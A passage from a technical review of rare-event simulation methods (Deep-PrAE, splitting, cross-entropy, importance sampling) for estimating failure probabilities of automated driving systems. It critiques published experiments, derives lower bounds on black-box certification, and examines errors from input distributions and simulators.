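| Car-following | 15 | Unknown | 10,000 over both stages | Cross-entropy, splitting, lazy learner, plain Monte Carlo |

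Arief and colleagues report a "relative error" for each estimate and define it as the variance of one run's output divided by the squared mean, but their percentages cannot follow that definition. In the random-walk problem, they give plain Monte Carlo a relative error of 15 per cent after a million runs. Under their definition it would be about 1/μ, which is in the thousands, regardless of the number of runs. The 15 per cent must describe the average of all the runs. It is probably the standard error of that average, or the half-width of a confidence interval, divided by the estimate.

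Even this reading does not fit every number. The lazy learner, which uses the region outside the hull directly, has a relative error above 500 per cent on one problem. But its estimate is an average of non-negative weights, and the standard error computed from such a sample cannot exceed 100 per cent of the average.

### Two failure regions in two dimensions

The first problem has two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. The system fails when its score, which combines four S-shaped functions, exceeds γ. The failure set has two dominating points. At γ = 1.8 they lie about ten standard deviations from the mean, and plain Monte Carlo would need more than 10^25 runs for a standard error of 10 per cent. Arief and colleagues knew the score function, so they could compute a reference value with 50,000 draws from a suitable mixture.

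Cross-entropy with a single Gaussian found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, yet its relative error was below 5 per cent for γ < 2, so the tester would have had no warning. The method did well with two Gaussians, so the failure came from the choice of distribution family. Arief and colleagues describe the single-Gaussian version as overly simple.

Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. This result is harder to interpret, because neither the conference paper nor the main text of the longer one gives the number of samples, levels or random-walk steps that splitting used. If splitting had the same 30,000 runs as Deep-PrAE, it could have used about 250 samples and five steps at each of 23 levels, whereas Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps. The code is public, so others can rerun the comparison with different settings.

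Even with perfect moves, estimates from 250 samples per level would scatter by more than a factor of two, and a typical one would be about a third below μ because their distribution has a long upper tail. So splitting may have lost one of the failure regions, or it may have had too few samples.

Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds enclosed the reference value at every γ, even though its first-stage runs came from the same single-Gaussian sampler that had missed half the failures. The modified version, which runs the real system in the second stage, was as accurate as cross-entropy with two Gaussians.

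At γ = 2, however, the upper bound had a relative error of about 40 per cent. If that is a standard error, Chebyshev's inequality gives less than 84 per cent confidence that the estimate is not materially below μ, no matter how wide a margin is allowed. More second-stage draws would fix this with little extra computation.

Arief and colleagues report that the lazy learner's upper bound was up to two orders of magnitude looser than Deep-PrAE's, and they attribute this to the lazy learner's many redundant dominating points. This is puzzling because, with the same hull, the exact probability of Deep-PrAE's region is at least as high as that of the lazy learner's. Redundant points can make an estimate noisier without enlarging the region.

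The lazy learner may have used fewer safe samples, or its estimates may have been too noisy for a comparison. The threshold check may also have been inexact, in which case Deep-PrAE's region might have missed some failures. The reported results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The outside of a ball

In the second problem, the system fails when a vector of five independent Gaussian inputs, each with variance 0.5, lies at a distance of γ or more from the origin. This failure set, mentioned earlier, has infinitely many dominating points. Arief and colleagues ran cross-entropy with 25, 50 or 75 Gaussians, and Deep-PrAE with networks of 10, 15 or 20 hidden nodes. The learned regions had between 49 and 153 dominating points, with the fewest for the smallest network.

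This problem has a simple exact answer, because the squared distance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. At γ = 4.75, μ is 1.37 × 10^-8. Arief and colleagues give 1.18 × 10^-8, so their reference value seems to be about 14 per cent too low. Compared with the corrected value, the cross-entropy underestimates would be slightly worse and Deep-PrAE's upper bounds slightly tighter.

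All three cross-entropy mixtures underestimated μ. With more than 20,000 samples, their relative errors were misleadingly small, and the same pattern held for γ between 4 and 6. Adding components reduced the underestimate, but the geometry makes this slow. If 50 Gaussians with the original covariance are centred on the ball's surface, at least a third of all directions lie more than 30 degrees from the nearest centre, however the centres are arranged. Counting only the nearest Gaussian, a failure in one of those directions has more than 400 times the weight of a failure at a centre. A typical sample contains too few of these high-weight failures.

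Deep-PrAE's estimates were all above μ, and larger networks gave tighter bounds. Geometry also limits how tight the bounds can be, because a safe region with flat faces has to fit inside the ball, so its faces lie below the ball's surface, where inputs are much more likely. If the region is convex and has one equal face for each dominating point, even the best arrangement gives an upper bound of roughly 40 times μ with 49 faces and roughly 7 times μ with 153. The network's region need not be convex, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a small network loosens the bound.

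Arief and colleagues also compare the 10-node network with the 50-component mixture, because the two proposals are about equally complex. Deep-PrAE had a much lower relative error, but the two errors refer to different quantities. Deep-PrAE was estimating the probability of its own learned region, and all the dominating points of that region were known.

### A ten-step random walk

The third problem is a walk that starts at zero and takes ten independent Gaussian steps. It fails if its position ever exceeds 11. Larger steps always lead to higher positions, so this failure set is exactly monotone.

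All of Deep-PrAE's upper bounds held, and the loosest was 2.5 times the true probability. Arief and colleagues varied how they divided 30,000 samples between the two stages. Using 17,500 samples in the first stage gave a tighter and more precise bound than using fewer, though they expect the second stage to do worse if the first takes many more.

Deep-PrAE estimates an upper bound on the failure probability with a relative error of under 5 per cent, but the bound itself may be 150 per cent too high. Plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of 15 per cent after a million runs. Comparing these two errors is less fair than comparing how many runs each method needs to give a similarly tight upper limit.

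Plain Monte Carlo's 15 per cent implies that μ is between about 4 × 10^-5 and 2 × 10^-4, depending on how one reads the percentage. With four or five failures, a tester can usually set a 95 per cent upper limit of about twice μ. Observing that many failures would take between 25,000 and 100,000 runs, at most six times the 17,500 simulator runs in Deep-PrAE's first stage. Plain Monte Carlo also does not need the failure set to be monotone. Deep-PrAE's advantage should grow for rarer failures, but this experiment does not test them.

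Arief and colleagues compare Deep-PrAE only with plain Monte Carlo, although they note that the problem allows an analytic design, which would have been a stronger competitor. The walk has ten dominating points, one for each step at which it can cross the limit, and a mixture centred on them would estimate μ itself.

### Car-following

The last problem, the one-minute car-following drive mentioned earlier, is the closest to a real safety test. Its 15 random inputs are throttle values for the leading car, and the simulator draws each from a Gaussian centred on the previous value.

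The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that Treiber and colleagues published in 2000 for simulating traffic, controls the automated car. Let v be the car's speed in metres per second, Δv the speed at which it is closing on the car ahead, and s the gap in metres. Its acceleration is

max{ a[1 − (v/30)⁴ − (s*/s)²], −d }, where s* = 2 + 1.5v + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The first two terms in the square brackets bring the car towards its free-road speed of 30 m/s. The third slows it when the gap is shorter than the desired gap s*, which increases with speed and closing speed. The constant b, a comfortable deceleration, is 1.67 m/s². The maximum acceleration a and the maximum deceleration d are both 2γ m/s², so a larger γ gives the car stronger brakes and makes crashes rarer.

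Suppose γ = 1 and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 32 metres behind a leading car that it is approaching at 5 metres per second. The desired gap is about 59 metres, and the first half of the expression gives a deceleration of 5.3 m/s², but the brakes allow only 2 m/s². In the crash that Arief and colleagues illustrate, the leading car brakes repeatedly until it is slowing faster than its follower can, and the cars collide after 23 seconds.

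The crashes in this test therefore come from weak brakes. Even at γ = 2, the braking limit is 4 m/s², well below what an ordinary car can reach in an emergency. The controller always receives the exact gap and both speeds, and it has no camera, neural network or tracking software that could fail unexpectedly. This makes the problem favourable for Deep-PrAE, because harder braking by the car ahead usually makes a crash more likely, but the only evidence of monotonicity is the two-dimensional slices described earlier.

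Plain Monte Carlo found no crash in 10,000 runs, and there is no reference value for μ. At γ = 1, Deep-PrAE's region had 42 dominating points, while the lazy learner's had 5,644, which took four times as long to find. Deep-PrAE's relative error was also about three times lower. These results support smoothing the hull's staircase boundary with a neural network.

It is less clear how tight the bounds were. Arief and colleagues say that Deep-PrAE's bounds were tighter than the lazy learner's ("10^-2 vs 10^-6 in general"), but they don't say what these numbers measure. If they are ratios of the lower bound to the upper, Deep-PrAE's upper bound was 100 times its lower bound. The claim is also puzzling for the same reason as in two dimensions.

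Splitting and cross-entropy with one Gaussian both gave stable estimates, but lower ones than cross-entropy with 64 Gaussians and the modified Deep-PrAE. Arief and colleagues conclude that the lower estimates were too low, because the methods that gave the higher estimates may themselves underestimate. This is plausible, but an importance-sampling estimate can also be too high if the sample contains a very large weight. The modified Deep-PrAE estimate is better evidence than the 64-Gaussian one, because its weights have a known upper bound if the failure set is monotone.

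### Four hundred seconds against 3.7 months

Arief and colleagues say that Deep-PrAE would need only 1,000 simulation runs to assess whether the crash rate at γ = 1 is below 10^-8, with a relative error of about 1 per cent. The runs would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

The two running times do not seem to refer to the same accuracy. For a standard error of 1 per cent of μ at μ = 10^-8, plain Monte Carlo needs 10^12 runs, which would fit into 3.7 months only if each took about ten microseconds. Deep-PrAE's 1 per cent is the relative error in its estimate of the learned region's probability. That probability must be below 10^-8 to show that the crash rate is below 10^-8, and a small relative error does not ensure this.

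Even in a simpler problem, 1,000 runs are too few to give a tight upper bound on μ. Suppose a system has 15 independent standard normal inputs and fails when their sum exceeds a level chosen to make μ equal to 10^-8. Each safe run rules out failure only in its own box, which contains very little of the space close to failure. Comparing volumes shows that no choice of 1,000 safe runs would bring the upper bound below 10^-4, which is 10,000 times μ.

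Each throttle value in the car-following test starts from the one before, so the values are correlated and a single safe run can rule out failure in more cases. The calculation therefore does not refute the claim, but 1,000 runs would be enough only if the correlation helped a great deal.

### Comparisons by other groups

Renganathan and Booth ran a more recent comparison, again to test their own method, a surrogate-guided sampler, on four problems with two to five inputs. They compared it with GPAIS, an earlier importance sampler that also relies on a Gaussian process, and with three versions of a two-stage method that uses part of its budget for the surrogate and the rest for the estimate. They did not include splitting or cross-entropy.

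One of the problems is the Herbie function, a standard bumpy test surface with two uniform inputs and four separate failure regions. In the run that Renganathan and Booth illustrate, the five starting points missed three of the four regions, but the algorithm had found all four within 45 evaluations. They repeated each experiment ten times. At a failure probability of 0.002, the estimates settled after about 100 evaluations, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 50,000 for a relative standard error of 10 per cent. At a failure probability of 9 × 10^-5, the estimates settled after about 200 evaluations.

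GPAIS consistently overestimated the failure probability. A simpler version of Renganathan and Booth's estimator, which averages the weights of the observed failures, consistently underestimated it, although it is unbiased in theory. Their preferred version first estimates the surrogate's failure probability from a large sample, without any real runs, and then uses the real runs to correct the surrogate's mistakes.

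This is a large saving, but on a smooth function with two inputs and a moderately rare failure. It gives little indication of how well the method would work at a failure probability of 10^-8 or with the 15 inputs of the car-following test.

Sinha and colleagues compared neural bridge sampling with splitting, Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with splitting and cross-entropy, and Renganathan and Booth compared their sampler with other surrogate methods. These results can't be combined to rank the methods, because the three groups have no test problem in common and each ran the competing methods itself. An independent comparison would need to give every method the same number of simulator runs and publish all the settings. The ball problem would be a good first test, because its exact failure probability is known for every γ.

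## What each guarantee assumes and promises

Without an assumption about the system, any method needs about as many runs as plain Monte Carlo to certify a small failure probability. Faster methods save runs by ruling out some kinds of system in advance, so choosing a method largely means choosing which assumption to make. An independent comparison could show which method does best on particular test problems, but it could not find one that saves runs on every system, because none exists.

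### A limit on every method

Divide the inputs into m cells, each with probability 1/m under p. Let system A never fail. For each cell j, let system B_j fail on every input in that cell and behave exactly like A elsewhere, so its failure probability is 1/m.

A tester has n runs, and may use random numbers and earlier results to choose each input. At the end, the tester either certifies that μ is below 1/m or declines to. Suppose the tester always certifies a system that cannot fail, and certifies a system with μ of 1/m or more at most 5 per cent of the time. The minimum number of runs then follows in four steps:

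1. Fix the random numbers and test A. Every run passes, so the tester works through one fixed sequence of inputs, which enters at most n cells, and then certifies A.
2. Test B_j with the same random numbers. If the sequence never enters cell j, every result is the same as before, so the tester wrongly certifies B_j.
3. Choose j at random. The sequence misses cell j with probability at least 1 − n/m, whatever the random numbers were.
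4. The chance of a wrong certificate, averaged over all the systems B_j, is therefore at least 1 − n/m. For at least one of them, it must be that high or higher.

The tester's 5 per cent limit requires 1 − n/m ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 0.95m. For a threshold of 10^-8, that is 95 million runs. If the tester may reject a failure-free system 5 per cent of the time, the minimum falls only to 0.9m.

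Scores and gradients do not change the result, because B_j can have the same scores as A up to the edge of its failing cell.

The limit becomes stricter if the failures can be scattered. If each cell is split into k smaller ones and the system fails on k small cells chosen at random, μ stays at 1/m. As k grows, the lowest possible chance of missing every failure rises from 1 − n/m towards (1 − 1/m)^n, which is the chance that n plain Monte Carlo draws all pass. So without an assumption about the system, no method that always certifies failure-free systems can improve on the rule of three.

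Computer scientists know the problem as approximate counting. There are N possible inputs, an unknown subset of them has some property, and each query shows whether one input has it. If all inputs are equally likely, μ is the fraction that have the property. *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials* (2019) sketches a proof that distinguishing a subset of size w from one of size 2w takes a number of queries proportional to N/w, or 1/μ. *Basic quantum subroutines* (2023) proves that, unless the tester can check every input, an estimate with relative accuracy ε needs a number of queries proportional to 1/(ε²μ), which is the same rate as plain Monte Carlo. The paper calls the result well known but reports finding no proof for general ε in the literature.

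*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar limit for AI evaluation. When a model fails only on a hidden set of inputs with probability μ, the worst-case expected error after n adaptive queries is at least (μ/4)(1 − nμ).

Being able to sample failures does not remove the limit either. *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials* also considers a tester who can draw failing inputs uniformly at random. This tester still needs either about 1/μ queries or on the order of √w draws, which is enough for the same failure to come up twice. Suppose a system has 15 input variables with 100 possible values each, and μ is 10^-8. Then 10^22 of the 10^30 possible inputs fail, and the tester needs either about 10^8 queries or around 10^11 draws. A generator such as DiFS can therefore produce many failures without providing enough information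 to estimate the probability of failure.

The faster methods are consistent with this limit because each assumes that systems like B_j do not occur. Such assumptions can save many runs. For example, if a system has one standard normal input and an orthogonally monotone failure set, a single safe run at 5.61 proves that μ is at most 10^-8.

### The methods compared

Splitting with confidence intervals relies on the same Poisson result as Tit and colleagues' test against a threshold. The number of replacements needed to reach failure, J, has a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/μ), so a confidence interval for that mean gives one for μ. For example, N = 1,000 and J = 17,300 give an estimate of about 3 × 10^-8 and a 95 per cent interval from 2.4 × 10^-8 to 4.0 × 10^-8. With 50 random-walk steps per replacement, this takes about 865,000 runs.

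The first table shows what each method requires. Its last column gives the largest number of inputs in the experiments described earlier.

| Method | Access to the system | Assumption about the failure set | Assumption about the inputs | Most inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Pass/fail | None | The tester can draw from p | About 3,000 |
| Importance sampling with known dominating points | Pass/fail, plus a description of the failure set | The list of dominating points is complete | Known density, Gaussian or light-tailed | 2 |
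| Cross-entropy method | Score | The chosen family can cover every important failure region, and the fitting succeeds | Known density | About 500 |
| Splitting (AMLS) | Score | Scores rise on the way to every important failure region | The tester can draw from p and compute density ratios | About 3,000 |
| Splitting with confidence intervals | Score | As for AMLS, with moves that amount to independent draws | As for AMLS | – |
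| Neural bridge sampling | Score and gradients, or a surrogate for the gradients | As for AMLS, with enough overlap between stages | Smooth density with a known gradient | – |
| Deep-PrAE | Pass/fail | Orthogonally monotone | Gaussian or another light-tailed distribution | 15 |

The second table shows what each method guarantees and what happens if its assumption about the failure set is wrong. It leaves out errors in p, which affect every method.

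| Method | Promise | When the promise holds | Error if the assumption is wrong | Can the samples reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Unbiased estimate and exact confidence interval | Any number of runs | No assumption to be wrong | – |
| Importance sampling with known dominating points | Unbiased estimate and efficiency certificate | Unbiased for any number of runs; the certificate describes growth as μ shrinks | Usually too low | Rarely |
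| Cross-entropy method | Unbiased final estimate, no certificate | Any number of final runs, but with no error bound | Usually too low | Rarely |
| Splitting (AMLS) | Estimate that converges to μ | In the limit of many samples | Usually too low, occasionally far too high | Rarely |
| Splitting with confidence intervals | Confidence interval, or a test with a fixed error rate | Any number of samples, if the draws are exact | Usually too low | Rarely |
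| Neural bridge sampling | Limit on the mean squared relative error | In the limit of many samples and long walks | Usually too low | Rarely |
| Deep-PrAE | Upper bound that is unlikely to fall materially below μ | Any number of first-stage runs, with enough second-stage draws | Can be too low | Sometimes, through a safe run more extreme than a failing one |

Wrong assumptions nearly always make the system look safer than it is. Deep-PrAE has the same weakness, but the tester is more likely to notice when this happens.

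Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling needs a smooth input distribution even when a surrogate supplies the gradient of the score, because the method also uses the gradient of the inputs' log-density.

Arief and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no proof that splitting is efficient when both the adaptive levels and the Metropolis–Hastings moves are taken into account. Lam, one of Deep-PrAE's developers, lists high-dimensional importance sampling among the remaining problems.

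### Unbiased estimates and upper bounds

Unbiasedness sounds like a stronger promise than Deep-PrAE's one-sided bound, but it mainly protects the tester from overestimating μ. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

P(μ̂ ≥ 20μ) ≤ 1/20.

With 95 per cent confidence, μ is more than a twentieth of the estimate. This holds for any proposal that can reach all the failures, even if it rarely samples some of them. There is no matching upper bound, because an unbiased estimator can fall far below μ on nearly every run and far above it on the rest.

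Repeating the experiment strengthens only the lower limit. The product of 30 independent unbiased estimates has mean μ^30, so the same inequality shows with 95 per cent confidence that μ exceeds their geometric mean divided by 20^(1/30) ≈ 1.105. For the earlier car with the sudden tracking fault, 30 splitting estimates might all come out near 10^-8. If they are unbiased, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that μ is above 0.9 × 10^-8. This is true, since μ is about 10^-6, but it does not help anyone decide whether the car is safe enough.

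If the failure set is monotone, Deep-PrAE errs by overestimating the failure probability. A tester can see when a bound is too high to be useful and respond with more runs, whereas an estimate that is too low makes the system look safer than it is.

### Sample growth and confidence at a given sample size

An efficiency certificate limits only how fast an estimator's relative error grows as μ shrinks, so a certified estimator can be worse than plain Monte Carlo at the μ that matters. For example, an estimator with a relative error of 10^9 per run for every μ has a certificate, and even the stronger property of bounded relative error. But at μ = 10^-8, plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of 10^8 per run and needs only a tenth as many runs. The certified estimator is better only when μ is below 10^-9.

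A tester with a fixed budget needs a confidence limit that holds for the number of runs made. Plain Monte Carlo gives one from the binomial distribution. Importance sampling also requires some control over the weights. Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit if the tester knows an upper bound on the true relative error. The relative error estimated from the sample can't replace that bound, as the earlier two-sided example showed.

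Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a ceiling on the weights instead. If no weight can exceed W, then with confidence 1 − β,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V̂·ln(2/β)/n) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted results. The theorem as printed extends the square root too far, but its proof gives this version. The formula adapts an inequality that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, and does not require the estimate to be normally distributed. Its last term allows for large weights that happen not to appear in the sample.

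Dietrich and colleagues obtain the ceiling from a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the inputs from p. If half the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 2. The formula then holds for any failure set and any proposal. But at 95 per cent confidence the last term is about 8.6W/n, and W is at least 1 for a defensive mixture, so the upper limit is always at least 8.6/n. That is nearly three times the 3/n that plain Monte Carlo gives when no run fails. This is consistent with the query limit, which implies that a bound that assumes nothing about the failure set cannot improve on the rule of three.

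The result is very different if the ceiling comes from knowledge of the failure set. The table compares the 95 per cent upper limits from 10,000 runs on a simple system. The system has one standard normal input and fails when that input exceeds 5.61, so μ is 10^-8.

| Method | Ceiling on the weights | Typical upper limit | Assumption about the failure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | – | 3 × 10^-4 | None |
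| Half the draws from p, half from N(5.61, 1) | 2 | 1.7 × 10^-3 | None |
| All draws from N(5.61, 1) | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 1.08 × 10^-8 | No failures below 5.61 |

The two importance samplers give almost the same estimate. Their limits differ by a factor of about 160,000 because the tester can rule out large weights only by assuming there are no failures below 5.61. If that assumption is wrong, the third limit is wrong too.

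Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on failures with a probability of around 1 per cent, a range where a defensive mixture can help. They started from a candidate "viable initial set", a set of starting conditions from which a simplified model predicts that the system will meet its specification. They then estimated how often the system fails from those conditions in a more accurate simulation. They used a Gaussian process to learn where the failures lie, and their proposal distribution drew extra samples from a polytope around that region.

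In a test of adaptive cruise control, the simplified model assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². The new upper limit approached the failure probability of 0.00845 at a rate close to 1/n, while the binomial limit approached it at about 1/√n. The faster rate cannot continue indefinitely, because the draws from p keep the variance above zero.

In the other test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the new limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit was 0.0143, both at a confidence level of 1 − 10^-6, compared with a reference value of 0.0137. By the formula, even an ideal proposal would typically give about 0.0139, so the last digit means little. Only 15 per cent of the draws came from the learned region, which had missed some of the failures. The limit is still valid because the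 other 85 per cent came from p.

The same inequality could improve the second stage of Deep-PrAE, where the search for dominating points gives an upper bound, w, on the weights. In the earlier worked example, w is 0.003 and the learned region has a probability of 3.6 × 10^-5. With 42,000 draws, the inequality typically gives an upper limit of 3.9 × 10^-5. Chebyshev's inequality gave 4.0 × 10^-5, but required the tester to know the true relative error. The new limit uses the sample variance instead, though it still depends on monotonicity.

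### An informative score or a monotone failure set

Splitting needs a score that leads to every important group of failures, and Deep-PrAE needs a monotone failure set. Neither assumption implies the other. In the earlier example of an error in the measured gap, a score can rise smoothly towards both kinds of crash, which suits splitting, but the failure set is not monotone. In another problem, harder braking by the leading car might always be worse, but the simulator might report only whether a crash occurred. Deep-PrAE can use those results, but splitting has no score to rank them by.

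The two assumptions also differ in what a safe run proves. Under monotonicity, a safe run proves that every input in the box between it and the origin is safe. A score gives a comparable guarantee only if the tester knows how fast it can change. Suppose the smallest gap can change by at most 3 metres when the input moves by one unit. A run with a smallest gap of 12 metres then proves that there is no failure within four units. For a black-box system, nobody knows such a rate, and sampling can only show that a proposed rate is too low. Splitting does not use a rate, so its safe runs guide the search but prove nothing about nearby inputs.

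When a system has many inputs, a safe run rules out failure in only a small part of the input space, and monotonicity is less plausible. For example, brightening one pixel of a photograph may make a classifier more or less likely to err, depending on the other pixels.

Arief and colleagues compare their assumption, orthogonal monotonicity, with one that Deo and Murthy made in 2021. Deo and Murthy require a risk score that grows at a known rate far from the origin, so if a sufficiently extreme input fails, every larger multiple of it fails too. Orthogonal monotonicity implies the same for inputs with no negative coordinates. It also covers changes in a single coordinate and does not require a score. Under Deo and Murthy's assumption, their importance sampler has an efficiency certificate.

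### Choosing a method

A tester who only needs to know whether μ is below some threshold should first check whether plain Monte Carlo is feasible, as it often is. At one second per run, 1,000 machines can make 3 × 10^8 runs in three and a half days. If none of those runs fails, the tester can put an upper limit of 10^-8 on μ. Estimating a μ of 10^-8 to within 10 per cent would take the same machines about 15 months.

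When the failure set has a known formula, as in the random-walk problem, a mixture centred on the dominating points is difficult to improve on. Few autonomous systems are that simple, but engineers sometimes know enough about one component to use this method.

Splitting suits a neural network tested on its own, where each input may have thousands of dimensions but the network can process millions of inputs a second. If gradients are available, neural bridge sampling or Tit and colleagues' gradient-based sampler may need fewer runs of the network. The tester should report the result as an estimate and not treat the spread between repeated estimates as a confidence interval for μ.

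For a complete driving simulator, the choice depends more on what the developer already has. Uesato and colleagues' predictor is attractive if the developer has records of failures in earlier versions. If each run takes hours and there are only a few inputs, a surrogate-guided sampler makes better use of a few hundred runs. The cross-entropy method is reasonable when engineers expect only a few kinds of failure and can give the proposal distribution a component for each.

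Deep-PrAE fits a narrower set of problems, those with only a few inputs and a physical reason to expect monotonicity, where the tester prefers a loose upper bound to an estimate that might be too low. If a system has no useful score, no monotonicity and no history of failures, the tester can only use the rule of three.

### Feeding splitting samples to Deep-PrAE

A tester can sometimes combine splitting with Deep-PrAE, because Arief and colleagues allow the first-stage samples to come from any sampler. The tester first runs splitting and saves every input it tries, including rejected moves, with a pass/fail label. The tester then thins the saved inputs to a number the optimiser can handle and uses them as Deep-PrAE's first-stage samples.

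The later levels of splitting are a good source of safe inputs for the hull because they contain many that come close to failure and are still fairly likely under p. If the random walks miss a group of failures, the hull will probably have few boxes near those failures, which loosens the upper bound. When the upper bound is far above the splitting estimate, the tester can run the real system at the dominating points of the learned region, which are its most likely uncleared inputs. A safe result enlarges the hull, and a failure may reveal a group of failures that splitting missed.

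Thinning is essential at the sample sizes that Webb and colleagues use. In the earlier worked example, splitting used about 8 × 10^7 evaluations. With 15 inputs and no thinning, the threshold check would need about 1.2 billion binary variables.

The saved runs also help with the earlier check for violations of monotonicity. With Webb and colleagues' settings, the extra round at the failure level tries 10 million moves, all starting from failing inputs. If each input has 15 coordinates, and each coordinate is equally likely to rise or fall, about 300 of these moves raise all 15. Every one of those 300 must lead to another failure if the failure set is monotone. The tester can also choose such moves deliberately to check much more thoroughly with the same number of runs.

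## From a simulated probability to a claim about a deployed system

All the methods above estimate the failure probability μ for an assumed input distribution p and a given simulator. A claim about a deployed system also requires p to match the conditions the system will meet and the simulator to behave as the real system would. More runs cannot correct an error in either, because every run uses the same p and the same simulator.

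### How errors in the input distribution grow

Suppose a tester models a system's only input as normally distributed, and the system fails when that input is at least 5.6 standard deviations above its mean. The failure probability μ is then about 1.1 × 10^-8. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the tester assumed, the failure threshold is only 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, and μ is about 17 times higher. If it is 10 per cent smaller, μ is about 44 times lower.

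The shape of the distribution matters even more. The table includes two Student t distributions, which are bell-shaped like the normal but have heavier tails, especially with few degrees of freedom.

| True distribution of the input | μ | Compared with the assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, as assumed | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1% larger | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 1.4 times |
| Normal, standard deviation 10% larger | 1.8 × 10^-7 | 17 times |
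| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom, same standard deviation | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 115 times |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom, same standard deviation | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 4,400 times |

If the input is normal, about 200,000 independent observations are enough to estimate the standard deviation so that μ is accurate to within 10 per cent. That is close to the 174,000 closing lane changes that Zhao and colleagues used, and far below the 4 × 10^10 runs that plain Monte Carlo needs. But this reduction depends entirely on assuming that the input is normal. The largest of 200,000 normal observations is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the recordings contain nothing near the failure level. With only 1,000 observations, a standard test for heavy tails would fail to detect the t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom more than half the time.

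### Fitting and stress-testing the traffic model

To fit a driving distribution, engineers usually extract one type of situation from recorded traffic, describe each instance by a few numbers such as speed and gap, and fit a joint distribution to those numbers. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, review one such system, which retrieves recordings of a chosen manoeuvre, learns the joint distribution of its parameters and generates plausible variations. Practitioners told them that the correlations between parameters are difficult to capture.

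Such correlations can largely determine μ. Suppose a crash requires two standard normal inputs to both exceed 4. Then μ is 1.0 × 10^-9 if the inputs are independent, and about 500 times higher if their correlation is 0.5.

With extreme value theory, the tester can fit the tail using only the most extreme observations. This stops the many ordinary drives from determining its shape, but it leaves few data points for the fit, and the tester still has to extrapolate beyond them.

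The tester can check robustness by recomputing μ for every parameter value that is plausible given the recordings and reporting the highest result. With importance sampling this needs no new runs, because the tester can reweight the saved failures using a different p. The reweighted estimate is reliable only if the original proposal also covers the failures that contribute most to μ under the new p.

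A more cautious approach considers every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from p is at most η. The highest failure probability among them, μ′, satisfies

μ′ ln(μ′/μ) + (1 − μ′) ln((1 − μ′)/(1 − μ)) = η.

Widening a normal distribution by 10 per cent gives a divergence of 0.0097. For that η and μ = 1.1 × 10^-8, the worst-case limit μ′ is about 9 × 10^-4. If the true distribution is the wider normal, this limit is valid but about 5,000 times the true failure probability, because the worst case moves probability directly onto the failures. A useful worst-case limit for very rare failures therefore needs a narrower set of alternative distributions, which the tester has to justify from knowledge of traffic.

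### Naturalistic traffic with selected dangerous manoeuvres

Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a traffic model from naturalistic driving data and applied importance sampling inside it. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), the surrounding vehicles follow the fitted behaviour nearly all the time. At critical moments, the method makes selected vehicles more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and corrects for the change with a likelihood ratio. Because the method leaves most actions unaltered, the importance weights do not collapse even though a drive contains many random actions.

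Their 2023 paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trains a neural network to choose the manoeuvres. The network learns nothing from the uneventful moments that make up most of a drive, so the method removes them from the training data. Feng and colleagues then drove a real automated car among simulated vehicles on highway and urban test tracks, and reported that evaluation was 10^3 to 10^5 times faster than in naturalistic traffic.

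Using a real car avoids errors from simulating its brakes, steering and tyres. But the surrounding vehicles exist only in the computer, so the car's sensors do not have to detect them. The estimate is also unbiased only for the fitted traffic model. If that model makes abrupt cut-ins too rare, the estimated crash rate will be too low.

### Errors in the simulator

In the earlier adaptive cruise control test by Dietrich and colleagues, 0.845 per cent of the supposedly safe starting conditions ended in a collision because one constant in the model was wrong. The brakes were weaker than the model assumed. That figure is not a road crash rate, because the researchers assumed that all the starting conditions were equally likely.

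Simulations often bypass the sensors and give the driving software the true positions of other vehicles with some random noise added. Warner and colleagues used this approach to test a commercial truck's software. The standard deviation of their noise is 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance along the road, and 0.2 metres plus 0.625 per cent of the distance across it. They treat these values, which they did not fit to a real sensor, as upper limits for an acceptable sensor, and argue that a truck with such a sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

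This is a reasonable way to avoid measuring every sensor, but it limits only the size of the errors, and their pattern over time also matters. If the errors are independent between time steps, as the noise model implies, the chance that 50 in a row fall on the same side is about 2 × 10^-15. A slightly misaligned camera could produce that pattern on every drive with errors well within the limit.

Other road users are harder to model because they react to what the automated car does, and replayed recordings of traffic leave this out. If the automated car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed vehicle behind may drive into it, although a human driver would have slowed down. At the carmaker where Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners, many scenarios still came from such logs, and engineers could not freely modify them. Learned driver models do react, but engineers have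 to check that they react realistically in near-crashes, which are scarce in the recordings.

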